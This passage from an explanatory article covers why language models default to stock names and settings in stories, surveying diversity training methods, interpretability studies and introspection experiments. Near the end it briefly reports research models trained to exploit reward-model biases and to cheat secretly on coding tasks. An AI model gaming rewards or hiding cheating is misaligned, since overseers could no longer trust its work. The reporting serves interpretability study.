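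They then compared the usual rules with an artificial filter that, for the first two tokens of the answer, kept only those the judge had accepted. For each of the usual rules, they used the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of the answers acceptable. The average embedding distance was 0.25 with temperature alone, 0.33 with the best of the usual rules and 0.40 with the artificial filter. The scores varied a lot between tests, but they suggest that good alternatives remain in the model's distribution and that temperature is a poor way to reach them.

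The problem grows with the number of choices in a story. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities fall off steeply from one candidate to the next, and almost every answer must be acceptable, adjusting the temperature can achieve at most about 1/2^m of the possible variety, where m is the number of points with a real choice. With ten such points, that is about a thousandth. The proof assumes that all answers have the same length and that a given point has the same number of good options in every answer, so it illustrates how the losses multiply but doesn't give a figure for real stories.

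Springer and colleagues came closer to measuring plots. They had models continue "Once upon a time" at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, then had another model label each story's main character, location, genre and other features. For models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raising the temperature lowered the stories' judged quality and, beyond a certain point, no longer made them more varied.

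This counts against the idea that post-training only sharpened a good set of probabilities and that changing the temperature can restore them. Typicality bias could still be one influence, because a story is hundreds of tokens long, and changing the temperature at every token isn't the same as reversing a change in the probabilities of whole stories.

### Training on rare answers and against common tokens

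If ordinary preference training makes a model's writing less varied because it ignores repetition, choosing training pairs partly for rarity should make the writing more varied again. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverse Preference Optimization* with a method called DivPO. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then picks the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. Training is otherwise the same as in DPO. A good story about a bus driver could thus be preferred to a weak one about a lighthouse, even if another lighthouse story had the highest score.

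In one test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, and it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO made the three details up to 30% more varied than in the original model and up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO, without reducing measured quality, but higher temperatures reduced quality sharply.

The ordinary DPO run is more informative about causes than DivPO's success. It trained the model to favor correctly formatted answers over incorrectly formatted ones, and nobody had rated the names, yet the model's variety fell. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's choice of names even when no rater prefers a name such as Astrid. Similar narrowing occurred in the earlier experiment that rewarded 1 and 2 equally.

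Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with stories about as good as those from standard methods in head-to-head comparisons. Their keyword test asks only for five words that might appear in a story with a given title, which makes variety easy to count. But a story containing five unusual words can still have a familiar plot.

John Joon Young Chung and colleagues also made training sensitive to repetition in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025). According to *Narrative Flattening*, they added terms to DPO's objective that account for how much an answer differs from others.

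Suppressing individual tokens is a narrower intervention. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech and colleagues describe a sampler that backtracks whenever a banned phrase appears and tries a different continuation. With long lists of phrases, the sampler can backtrack hundreds of times in one text, and frequent backtracking reduces generation speed by 69% to 96%. They therefore also devised a method that trains the model on texts cut off just before a banned phrase, teaching it to prefer other tokens to the phrase's first token.

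If each overused name is a separate habit, this training should remove the banned names without affecting the others. If the names are alternatives for the same place in the story, other names should become more common, as they do after a ban in the prompt. The results fall between these two predictions. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a suppression rate of about 90% for the training method, with a loss of quality below 1%. In their own test, a version of Gemma 3 trained this way had a collision probability of 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version. But Tiber was still its most common name, and they report that other names became more common as the banned ones declined. The training also halved the repetition of stock sentence openings in English, but the most common Spanish opening stayed the same.

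### Changing the examples a model imitates

Springer and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that SFT examples set the defaults. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each from a collection of artificial short stories labeled by topic and character type. Each set covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. If models adopt the variety of their examples, those trained on fewer topics should write about fewer topics.

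The output was more varied when the examples were more varied, and the same was true of character types. The number of examples was the same each time and no scoring took place, so neither can explain the difference. The models had only 2.5 billion parameters and the test covered broad topics, not names or lighthouses, but the mechanism should apply to those details too.

In another experiment, increasing the number of SFT examples made a model's stories less varied. More examples let a model fit them more closely, which reduces its variety if the examples have little themselves. A closer fit could also explain why larger post-trained models in the study wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, even though larger base models wrote more varied ones.

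Springer and colleagues then tried to keep SFT from narrowing the content. During pretraining, they placed short tags before each passage giving details such as its topic, location and characters. The SFT answers were tagged too, but training didn't correct the model's errors in predicting the tags, so the examples had little direct influence on which tags it chose. Given a request, the finished model first writes tags such as "LOCATION:Baghdad" and then a story that fits them.

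If the narrowing came mainly from learning what the SFT examples were about, training with tags should preserve most of the base model's variety. On an average of variety across eight story features, the 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56. Ordinary SFT reduced that to 6.88, while the model with tags scored 8.30, avoiding about 85% of that drop. When the same model wrote stories without first writing tags, its score fell to 7.01. Its parameters had not changed, so the variety depended on having a varied plan in context before the story began.

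The tags had little effect on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the two versions averaged 62.3% and 62.4%. The stories were also judged similar in quality at comparable settings, but the models were small and the writing was often poor. One printed example avoids the usual cottage in the moonlight but is weakly written, describing a rise in crime followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

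Developers can also change the fiction a model trains on. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that continues a base model's pretraining on varied creative writing. It then restores the ability to follow instructions by applying the differences between the parameters of the original base model and those of its instruction-trained version. The last stage is RL that rewards variety. If the preference for lighthouses lies in those parameter differences, applying them could bring it back too. Checking the model's stories for lighthouses before the RL stage would show whether it did.

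Fine-tuning a model on one author's books would also test the influence of the examples. If examples set the defaults, that author's usual people and places should replace the keeper and the lighthouse. Successful imitation would show that the defaults can change. The stories might become better and less recognisable as a model's work, but they might be just as repetitive as before, because one author's books cover a limited range too.

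### Why a remedy can work without revealing the cause

A fix can work without showing what caused the problem. A program that rejects repeated names would reduce the number of characters called Elias whatever had made the name common, even a developer's hidden instruction. DivPO acts on preference training, but it could also offset a narrow set of SFT examples. Verbalized sampling grew out of a theory about raters, but it also works on models that have never learned from raters' choices. OpenAI removed both the goblin reward and the creature words, so it is similarly unclear how much each contributed to the model's use of goblins.

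Experiments that vary one suspected cause and keep the rest fixed give better evidence. The experiment with artificial stories shows that less varied SFT examples are enough to make a model's stories less varied. The test with invented people shows that preference training can reduce a model's variety further, even when nobody has judged the names. These results and Olmo's large loss of variety during SFT suggest that SFT examples establish many of the defaults and later training sometimes strengthens them.

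These interventions provide less support for typicality bias, because none of them changed how strongly raters preferred predictable text. The bias may still contribute, but the success of verbalized sampling doesn't establish that it does. There is much stronger evidence that the models haven't completely lost the ability to make less common choices, since lists, tags and pictures in the prompt lead the same models to choices they seldom make by default.

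## What has been observed inside the network

A change of prompt can bring out a model's rarer choices, so the same network must compute a high probability for the lighthouse in some contexts and a low one in others. Researchers can record every number in that computation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers represent and which of them affect the story.

### Activations, features and interventions

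A language model's network is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and passes an updated list to the next layer. The final layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers call these lists activations. They change with the text, while the model's parameters stay the same from one request to the next.

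A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions that track a concept. A direction is a rule for combining the activation's numbers into one score. For example, an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) give a score of 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. If the score is high whenever the text is about the sea and low otherwise, the direction tracks the sea. A causal intervention changes the score and then lets the network finish its computation. In this example, removing the direction changes the activation to (0, 4).

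Researchers need to intervene on a network's activations to learn what causes its output, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, demonstrate this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, they detected the word "Spanish" in its activations and replaced it with "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" was about equally detectable in all these tasks. So finding "lighthouse" in a model's activations while it writes a story set at one would not show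 that this representation caused the model to choose that setting.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence that a model can prepare a word in advance comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line by choosing sensible words until the end and then finding one that rhymed, which is what the researchers had expected.

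To find out, they trained a second network to imitate Haiku's activity using 30 million features that people can interpret more easily. For this couplet, they mapped how the features strengthened or weakened one another, working backwards from "rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then strengthened others that made Haiku more likely to end the line with that word.

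The map describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. This worked only at the line-break token.

The early activity also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model produced wording that led towards "habit" instead. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because a word could become likely early without affecting the words leading up to it.

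The researchers then inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 attempts if they tried each word once per poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include close substitutes.

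Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their set of features missed some words or because Haiku doesn't always plan. The experiment therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those accounts cover only a small fraction of what the network does. The method also uses Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.

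### Other models and other kinds of writing

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation by counting a word as planned only if some activity at an earlier position represents that word and influences all the tokens leading up to it. Activity that changes only the final word does not qualify.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested both parts in Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. When they altered features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen then kept the words written under the intervention, stopped intervening, and let the model supply the ending. It returned to the original rhyme in close to 60% of cases, so the words before the ending had evidently not changed enough to prepare for the new rhyme.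 The 60% is somewhat inflated because they intervened only on couplets the model had already rhymed correctly.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, probably an earlier account of the same research, concludes that even large models seldom plan far ahead. It does report planning one word ahead, where features for "accountant" lead a model to write "an" instead of "a". *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that other models also prepare a rhyme in advance, as Haiku does, but the evidence that models write towards the rhyme varies from model to model.

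Couplets are also an unusually favourable case for detecting planning. The first line limits the last word of the second to a few candidates, and the model has to reach one of them within about ten tokens. The prompt "Write a story" sets no such target. In the Gemini story, "lighthouse" is the second word, so the model could have produced it after "The" by ordinary next-token prediction, without planning. Planning might matter more for something that comes late, such as an ending in which the hero accepts a loss, but experiments on couplets can't show that a model prepares an ending hundreds of tokens in advance.

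A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text so far, so the same request in a fresh conversation produces essentially the same activations every time. If half of a model's stories have a lighthouse, the activations at the start of a story are essentially the same whether or not a lighthouse follows, so they can't contain a firm choice of setting. They can make a lighthouse likely, but random sampling determines whether a particular story gets one. Finding the cause of a default therefore means finding whatever raises its probability, which may not resemble a plan.

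### Words that are ready before they appear

Gurnee and colleagues developed a simpler way to read activations, which they call the Jacobian lens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the current activity tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

scores = W · J · h

Here h is the activation at some layer. J describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over later positions in 1,000 texts, and W converts the final layer's activation into a score for each token. The averaging favours words that the activation would promote in many contexts, so the highest-scoring words often include some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

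The researchers call the part of the activity that a few of these word directions can describe the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To swap two words, the researchers exchange the amounts of activity along the words' directions and leave everything else unchanged.

The paper includes its own rhyme experiment on Sonnet 4.5. The first line is "The soldier marched into the night", and the word "fight" scores highly at the start of the second line, which the model ends with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. This is one couplet, but it agrees with the Haiku result, which came from a different model and method.

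Their tests of free choices more closely resemble a model naming a character. They asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated the test across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, using replacement words that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the replacement word into the top five in 88% of trials.

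Another experiment found a default by accident. The researchers told Sonnet that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they began the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was processing the question, and inserting "lightning" at that stage led the model to report lightning instead. Activity during a question can therefore influence a later open choice, but proving that the earlier "elephant" activity caused the default would require removing it and checking whether the model answered "elephant" less often.

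### Fiction with the J-space suppressed

A default name or setting might not depend on the J-space, since the swap to French did not change how the model continued Spanish text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each token, Sonnet's predictions for most ordinary text changed little, but its answers to questions requiring an unstated intermediate step got much worse. Anthropic writes in a summary for general readers that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and simple recall.

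Suppressing the J-space lowered Sonnet's scores for writing sonnets to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, suppression only slightly lowered the graded quality of Sonnet's stories, although they contained less language about feelings and sensations. The two tests removed directions from different ranges of layers, so they don't show that sonnets depend on the J-space more than stories do.

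The change in the stories is evidence about style. When asked to describe how a person feels while waiting for bad news, the altered model still gave details about the person, but its answers read more like a log of events. Random disturbances of the same size did not have this effect. The test measured only the tone of the writing, and a less emotional story could still have the same character and setting, such as Elias in his lighthouse.

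If many similar training examples have made writing about a lighthouse as routine for a model as continuing a sentence in Spanish, the cause may lie outside the J-space, even if the word "lighthouse" shows up there. Names are also harder to study, because the basic lens has directions only for single tokens, and a model may split "Elara" into several. The researchers partly solved this by making directions from a model's average activations over passages written to lead up to a given word. They used these directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations during a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, and the model's answer changed from Russian to German.

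The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse" could all score highly, but the list would not show that Elias keeps the lighthouse. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what brings a word into the J-space, which is the most important thing to know when explaining a default.

### Reading and changing the events of open stories

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied activations as models answered the kind of open request that produces default stories. They had four models write 500 stories each in response to "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into 23,355 main events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a check on 30 stories, most human readers accepted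 92% of the events as main events.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the labels of the next event from the activations at the end of the current one. For comparison, they trained similar classifiers on embeddings of the same text. The table gives average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every event with a label above every event without it. The first column shows the score a predictor would get using only the frequency of each label.

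| Model | Label frequency only | Text embeddings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The probes also predicted at least the next four events better than the label frequencies did, but beyond the next event, the activations had no reliable advantage over the text embeddings. A reader could predict from the page, for example, that a quarrel between two sisters will probably lead to a later change in their relationship. The advantage for the next event shows only that simple classifiers can extract the information more easily from the activations than from these embeddings. It isn't evidence that the network holds secret information about the event, because the network computes its activations from the text.

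The researchers then intervened in OLMo by adding or subtracting the direction that predicted a change in a relationship throughout each story. They measured the strength of the intervention in standard deviations of the direction's ordinary variation. At 16 standard deviations, adding the direction raised the average share of relationship events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32, the share rose by 26 points or fell by 33, but of the 100 stories with the direction added, seven no longer contained any events and eight had disruptive repetition.

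These strengths are far outside the network's normal range, so the result shows that pushing hard on the direction changes what happens in OLMo's stories, but not that its usual small variations do. The intervention also changed the shares of other events, so its effect was not limited to relationships. Accurate prediction does not guarantee control. Gemma's probes had been the most accurate of all, but at high strengths both adding and subtracting the direction reduced relationship events, and many of the stories became incoherent.

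Jung and colleagues chose labels that don't depend on the plot, so a keeper's reunion with his daughter and a bus driver's reunion with his brother count as the same kind of event. This makes different stories comparable, but it also removes the details that make a story a default one. They cite a 2025 experiment that comes closer to those details, in which Dong and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt predict several properties of the answer, including the choice of character in a story. These predictions rely on differences between prompts, so they wouldn't explain why one open request keeps leading to Elias.

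### A habit that researchers put there

The closest example of a traced default comes from a model that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Researchers had deliberately trained it to satisfy known biases of reward models, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Unlike the lighthouse, this habit has a known origin, because SFT demonstrated it and RL rewarded it.

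The map of the network's activity showed a weak route to "chocolate" from features that represented the biases of reward models. Stronger routes led directly to the word from features that are active in ordinary recipes, such as features for herbs. Training had apparently attached the word to recipes in general. But suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables". Both findings can be true, because a weak influence can change the answer when two words are almost equally likely, and strong suppression can have effects that normal activity doesn't.

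A model's default of setting stories in a lighthouse could have a similar history. If scorers once favoured stories with a certain mood, training might have tied the word "lighthouse" directly to requests for stories, so that it no longer depended on the mood. Changing the model's internal representation of the mood would then have little effect on the setting, even though the mood was the original reason for the reward. The internal cause of a default in a finished model can thus differ from its cause during training.

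In the same model, the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation in chat format and received direct input from features for the format itself. This may help explain Yun and colleagues' finding that the chat template makes answers less varied, because the template's markers can activate a trained habit regardless of what the user asks.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared activations between training stages. When a user mentions having taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the finished model's activations contain words such as "unsafe" while it is still processing that sentence, but the base model's don't. They also followed a model that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the ordinary model's activations at the start of its answers to coding requests. These words appeared after fine-tuning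 on documents about cheating, grew stronger after RL on coding, and weakened after safety training.

Some of the evidence on stories suggests a similar sequence, in which fine-tuning introduces a habit and later training strengthens it. But this comparison concerned code, and it only recorded the words at each stage without changing them. None of the studies described here measured how a network's activity changes as its stories become less varied.

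### What tracing the lighthouse would involve

Explaining what causes a default story element, such as Elias or the lighthouse, would take four steps. None of the studies described here includes any of these steps for such an element.

1. Find where the element becomes likely. A researcher would record the probability of "lighthouse" at every position after "Write a story" and look for the layers and features that raise it. For comparison, the same measurements would cover settings that the model seldom uses, such as a bakery.
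2. Change that activity. Suppressing the features should make lighthouses rarer, and inserting them into a request about a bus driver should make them more common. Random changes of the same size should do neither.
3. Check the rest of the story. If the features represent the whole setting, the keeper, the stairs and the storm should become rarer too.
4. Repeat the work on the versions saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL.

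To see why the third step matters, suppose a model writes 100 stories, of which 50 have a lighthouse and 45 have a keeper. A program that blocks the word "lighthouse" might still leave 40 stories with a keeper, who now tends a "beacon tower". If suppressing the features leaves only six stories with a keeper, and most of the stories are set inland, the features influence the setting and not just the word for it.

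The fourth step would test the competing explanations by comparing the activity of the lighthouse features across versions of the model. If copying is responsible, a request for a story should already activate these features strongly in the base model. If inheritance is responsible, they should first become strongly active after SFT on model-written examples. If amplification is responsible, their activity should grow during DPO or RL. Each version would need to process the same opening words, because differences between their stories would otherwise affect the activations. Researchers would also have to find the features again in each version, since training can change the direction that represents a concept.

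Copying activity from one version into another would help show what the later training stages changed. If inserting the final model's activity into the SFT version made a lighthouse as likely as it is in the final model, the later stages would have changed how the request produces that activity. If the insertion had little effect, they probably changed how the following layers use it. Neither result would identify the training examples responsible, which methods such as influence functions try to do.

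Olmo is the obvious model for this work because its versions from every stage of development are public. Jung and colleagues recorded activations from 500 stories by a larger model in the Olmo family, but only at sentence boundaries. Their recordings therefore miss the activity at the second word of a story, where "lighthouse" might appear. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model again and save the activations at every token.

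## How far training statistics and a model's own account explain a story

Most of the evidence about a name such as Elias is statistical, but different processes can produce the same statistics. Those processes would respond differently to a new request or different training.

### Three processes behind one rate

The name Elias appears in about a quarter of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four models. A single model might use the name in 26% of its stories for any of several reasons. Training may have made the name likely whatever the story is about. It may instead have made quiet coastal settings likely, and the name tends to appear in stories set there. Or it may have made other material unlikely, such as fan fiction and adult content, and the name is common in the stories that remain.

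The table shows what each process predicts for the share of stories with an Elias, using invented numbers.

| Process | Open request | Lighthouses forbidden | Inland city required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is favoured directly | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| A coastal setting brings the name | 26% | 0% to 26% | 0% |
| Other material is avoided | 26% | 12% | 10% |

In the coastal row, half the stories are assumed to take place on a quiet coast, with an Elias in 52% of those and in no others. That puts him in 26% of all stories, a share that stays the same if a ban on lighthouses moves the stories to a harbour but falls to zero if it moves them inland. In the avoidance row, the model is assumed to have once written 900 unsuitable stories in every 1,000, none with an Elias, and training is assumed to have removed them all. Of the 100 that remain, 50 have a lighthouse, and 20 of those have an Elias.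 Six of the 50 without a lighthouse have an Elias, including one of the ten set in an inland city.

Requiring a city is therefore a better test than forbidding lighthouses. A ban also has to mention the lighthouse, and the mention may itself have an effect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activity representing the word was weaker than when he told them to think about it, but in most models it was still above its usual level.

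Neither request would identify avoidance with certainty, because a loose link between the coast and the name could also give 12% and 10%. Comparing the versions of the model saved before and after the scoring would be more useful. Avoidance does not change the proportions among harmless stories, so if it is the explanation, Elias should already have appeared in 26% of them before the scoring. If the scoring favoured the name directly, that share should have risen.

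In the existing data, Claude writes about lighthouses the most but hardly ever uses the name Elias, so a lighthouse setting doesn't lead every model to the name. If it does in Gemini's stories, Gemini must have learned that link.

### One story and many stories

The keeper's name in a single story depends partly on chance. In the earlier invented example, the probabilities were 60% for Elias, 30% for Mara and 10% for Dolores. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks Elias if it is below 0.6, Mara if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and Dolores if it is higher. If the number was 0.58, the keeper is Elias, but with 0.62 the same model would have named the keeper Mara in response to the same request.

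This story therefore has Elias and not Mara because of the random number, which has nothing to do with training. Training explains why the range for Elias is so wide and why Dolores seldom appears, but Elias had the same 60% chance in every story, including those in which the keeper is Mara.

When a rate is close to 100%, whatever explains the rate also explains nearly every individual answer. For example, Claude named the software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 of Voss's attempts. At a rate of 26%, the model usually picks another name, so explaining the rate doesn't explain most of an individual choice. A full explanation of one story would include the model's parameters, the request, the text written so far and the random draws. Someone who had saved all of these could regenerate the story, change one draw, and see which later events depended on it.

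### Finding a source and changing the training

Almost anything a model writes resembles text it was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's output and its training data. In one example, the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" in Olmo's Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The paper is right to call such a document only a potential source, because if a phrase occurs in hundreds of documents, removing the matched one from the training data would probably not change the story.

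An account is more informative if it includes how the output would differ under different training. The three processes would lead to different results here too. Suppose a developer removes every coastal story from the training examples but keeps enough inland stories with an Elias for the model to learn the name. Elias should remain common if training favours the name directly, but become rare if the coastal setting leads the model to the name. If avoidance is the cause, Elias should also become rarer when the developer keeps the lighthouse stories but drops the comparisons that penalise unsuitable material, because the other kinds of story would return.

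A match in the training data can't show which of the three processes was responsible, because all three need some stories with an Elias to start from. The experiment that varied the number of topics in the SFT examples did provide an explanation of this kind, but for the variety of topics rather than a name.

### Explaining behaviour by the training task

We can sometimes predict what a system will do without knowing how it works inside. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that the way to do this for language models is to consider the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They call this approach teleological, from the Greek word for a goal. Their 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, compares it to explaining why Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands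 of seeds a year, have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried food.

The approach predicts that a model will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term, P(output), is how probable the output is as text in general. In a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, a coded message has exactly one correct solution, so P(input | output) would be enough to identify it if the network estimated that term perfectly. Because a trained network's estimate is imperfect, several candidate solutions remain, and P(output) gives the most weight to the one that reads most like ordinary text.

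McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, and the results agreed with the prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted by 13 places, which is common on the internet. When they were shifted by 12, which is much rarer, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

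A request for a story has no single correct output, so P(input | output) in the formula becomes the probability that a given text follows a request such as "write a story". Suppose passages from novels are 1,000 times as common in the training text as short chatbot tales, but only one novel passage in a million follows such a request, compared with one chatbot tale in 100. Under the formula, a chatbot tale is then ten times as likely as a novel passage. The name Elara could be likely for the same reason, even though it is rare in web fiction.

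McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions about ciphers from the training task and then tested them. But an explanation of Elara based on how often the name follows open requests in the training data could be adjusted to fit almost any name, because nobody has measured that frequency. To make it a real prediction, someone would have to count the names that follow such requests before looking at the model's stories.

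McCoy and colleagues don't expect a model's training goals to explain all its properties, and they note that such explanations can mislead in biology as well. In the preprint, they add that a model may not calculate the two terms in the formula. The approach predicts how a system that solves the problem will tend to behave, and many mechanisms could produce that behavior.

They also leave out the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They conjecture that next-word prediction on internet text shapes a model more, because it makes up most of the training. That may be true of ciphers, but the length of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect on stories. Olmo's SFT was far shorter than its pretraining, yet its stories lost more than half of their variety during SFT.

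In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained with RL on reasoning problems. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable solutions to 92% for the most probable. On one task with acronyms, o1 was almost perfect on both the common and the rare version but used far more tokens on the rare one. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has been through. For a story, that includes the example answers and the scoring, so the analysis also has to consider what the scorers rewarded.

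### Levels of analysis

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place this kind of explanation within a scheme from cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For a cash register, the rules of arithmetic are a computational explanation of why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. They don't explain how the machine stores a number or which parts move.

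The scheme helps show where the explanations for the name "Elias" disagree. One is that the model favours the name directly, and another is that it sets the story on a coast, which makes the name more likely. These differ at the algorithmic level, but both could satisfy the same training objective equally well, so analysing the objective can't decide between them. The avoidance explanation is mainly a claim about the objective, because it concerns what the scoring penalised. Finding the activations that raise the probability of "Elias" would be work at the implementation level.

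Ku and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts Marr's levels. Some cognitive scientists would split the algorithmic level in two, and some advocates of neural networks doubt that many aspects of behaviour can be explained in terms of function. Neural networks also blur the line between the algorithm and its implementation. This is a serious problem for the coastal explanation, because a network may have no separate step at which it chooses a setting. The same activity could make both the lighthouse and the name likely at once, in which case "the setting comes first" would describe only the order of the words on the page.

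Ku and colleagues also write that GPT-4, when asked directly whether women are poor at management, gave a cautious answer that warned against stereotypes. But when researchers had it match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often linked Julia with home and weddings and Ben with offices and salaries. So what a model writes about its associations can differ from the associations that shape its other answers.

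### How a model described its own addition

If training statistics don't settle how a model produced a story, a result from Anthropic gives reason to doubt that the model's own account will. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found parallel routes, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

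Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix, roughly like turning the hand of a clock, and report strong evidence that the helix plays a causal role in addition.

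The false description probably arises because explanations of carrying are common in the training text, so a model can learn to write them separately from learning to add. Explanations of character names are also common, in author interviews and writing guides, and a model can learn to produce them regardless of how it came to write "Elias".

### Experiments on introspection

One failed description doesn't show that models can never report on their own activity. Lindsey tested whether they can by planting something for a model to report. To represent a word, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words. He added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it detected the injection and identified the word before it wrote anything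 that gave the word away.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection, so its successes were not lucky guesses. None of the base models tested detected injected thoughts more often than it raised false alarms. Post-training therefore seems to affect a model's reports about itself, as it does its stories.

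In later experiments on other models, success varied greatly with the concept and the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the smaller Gemma 3 12B gave the correct position in 83.7% of trials for one set of concepts and 18.3% for another. An average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of success with a particular concept, such as a name.

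*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows how much the surrounding text can matter. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B detected injections with 75.2% accuracy. When the prompt also included a document arguing that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because the false alarm rate rose to 97%. A user who asks why a model chose a name likewise assumes that there was a choice and a reason for it.

### "Why did you choose that name?"

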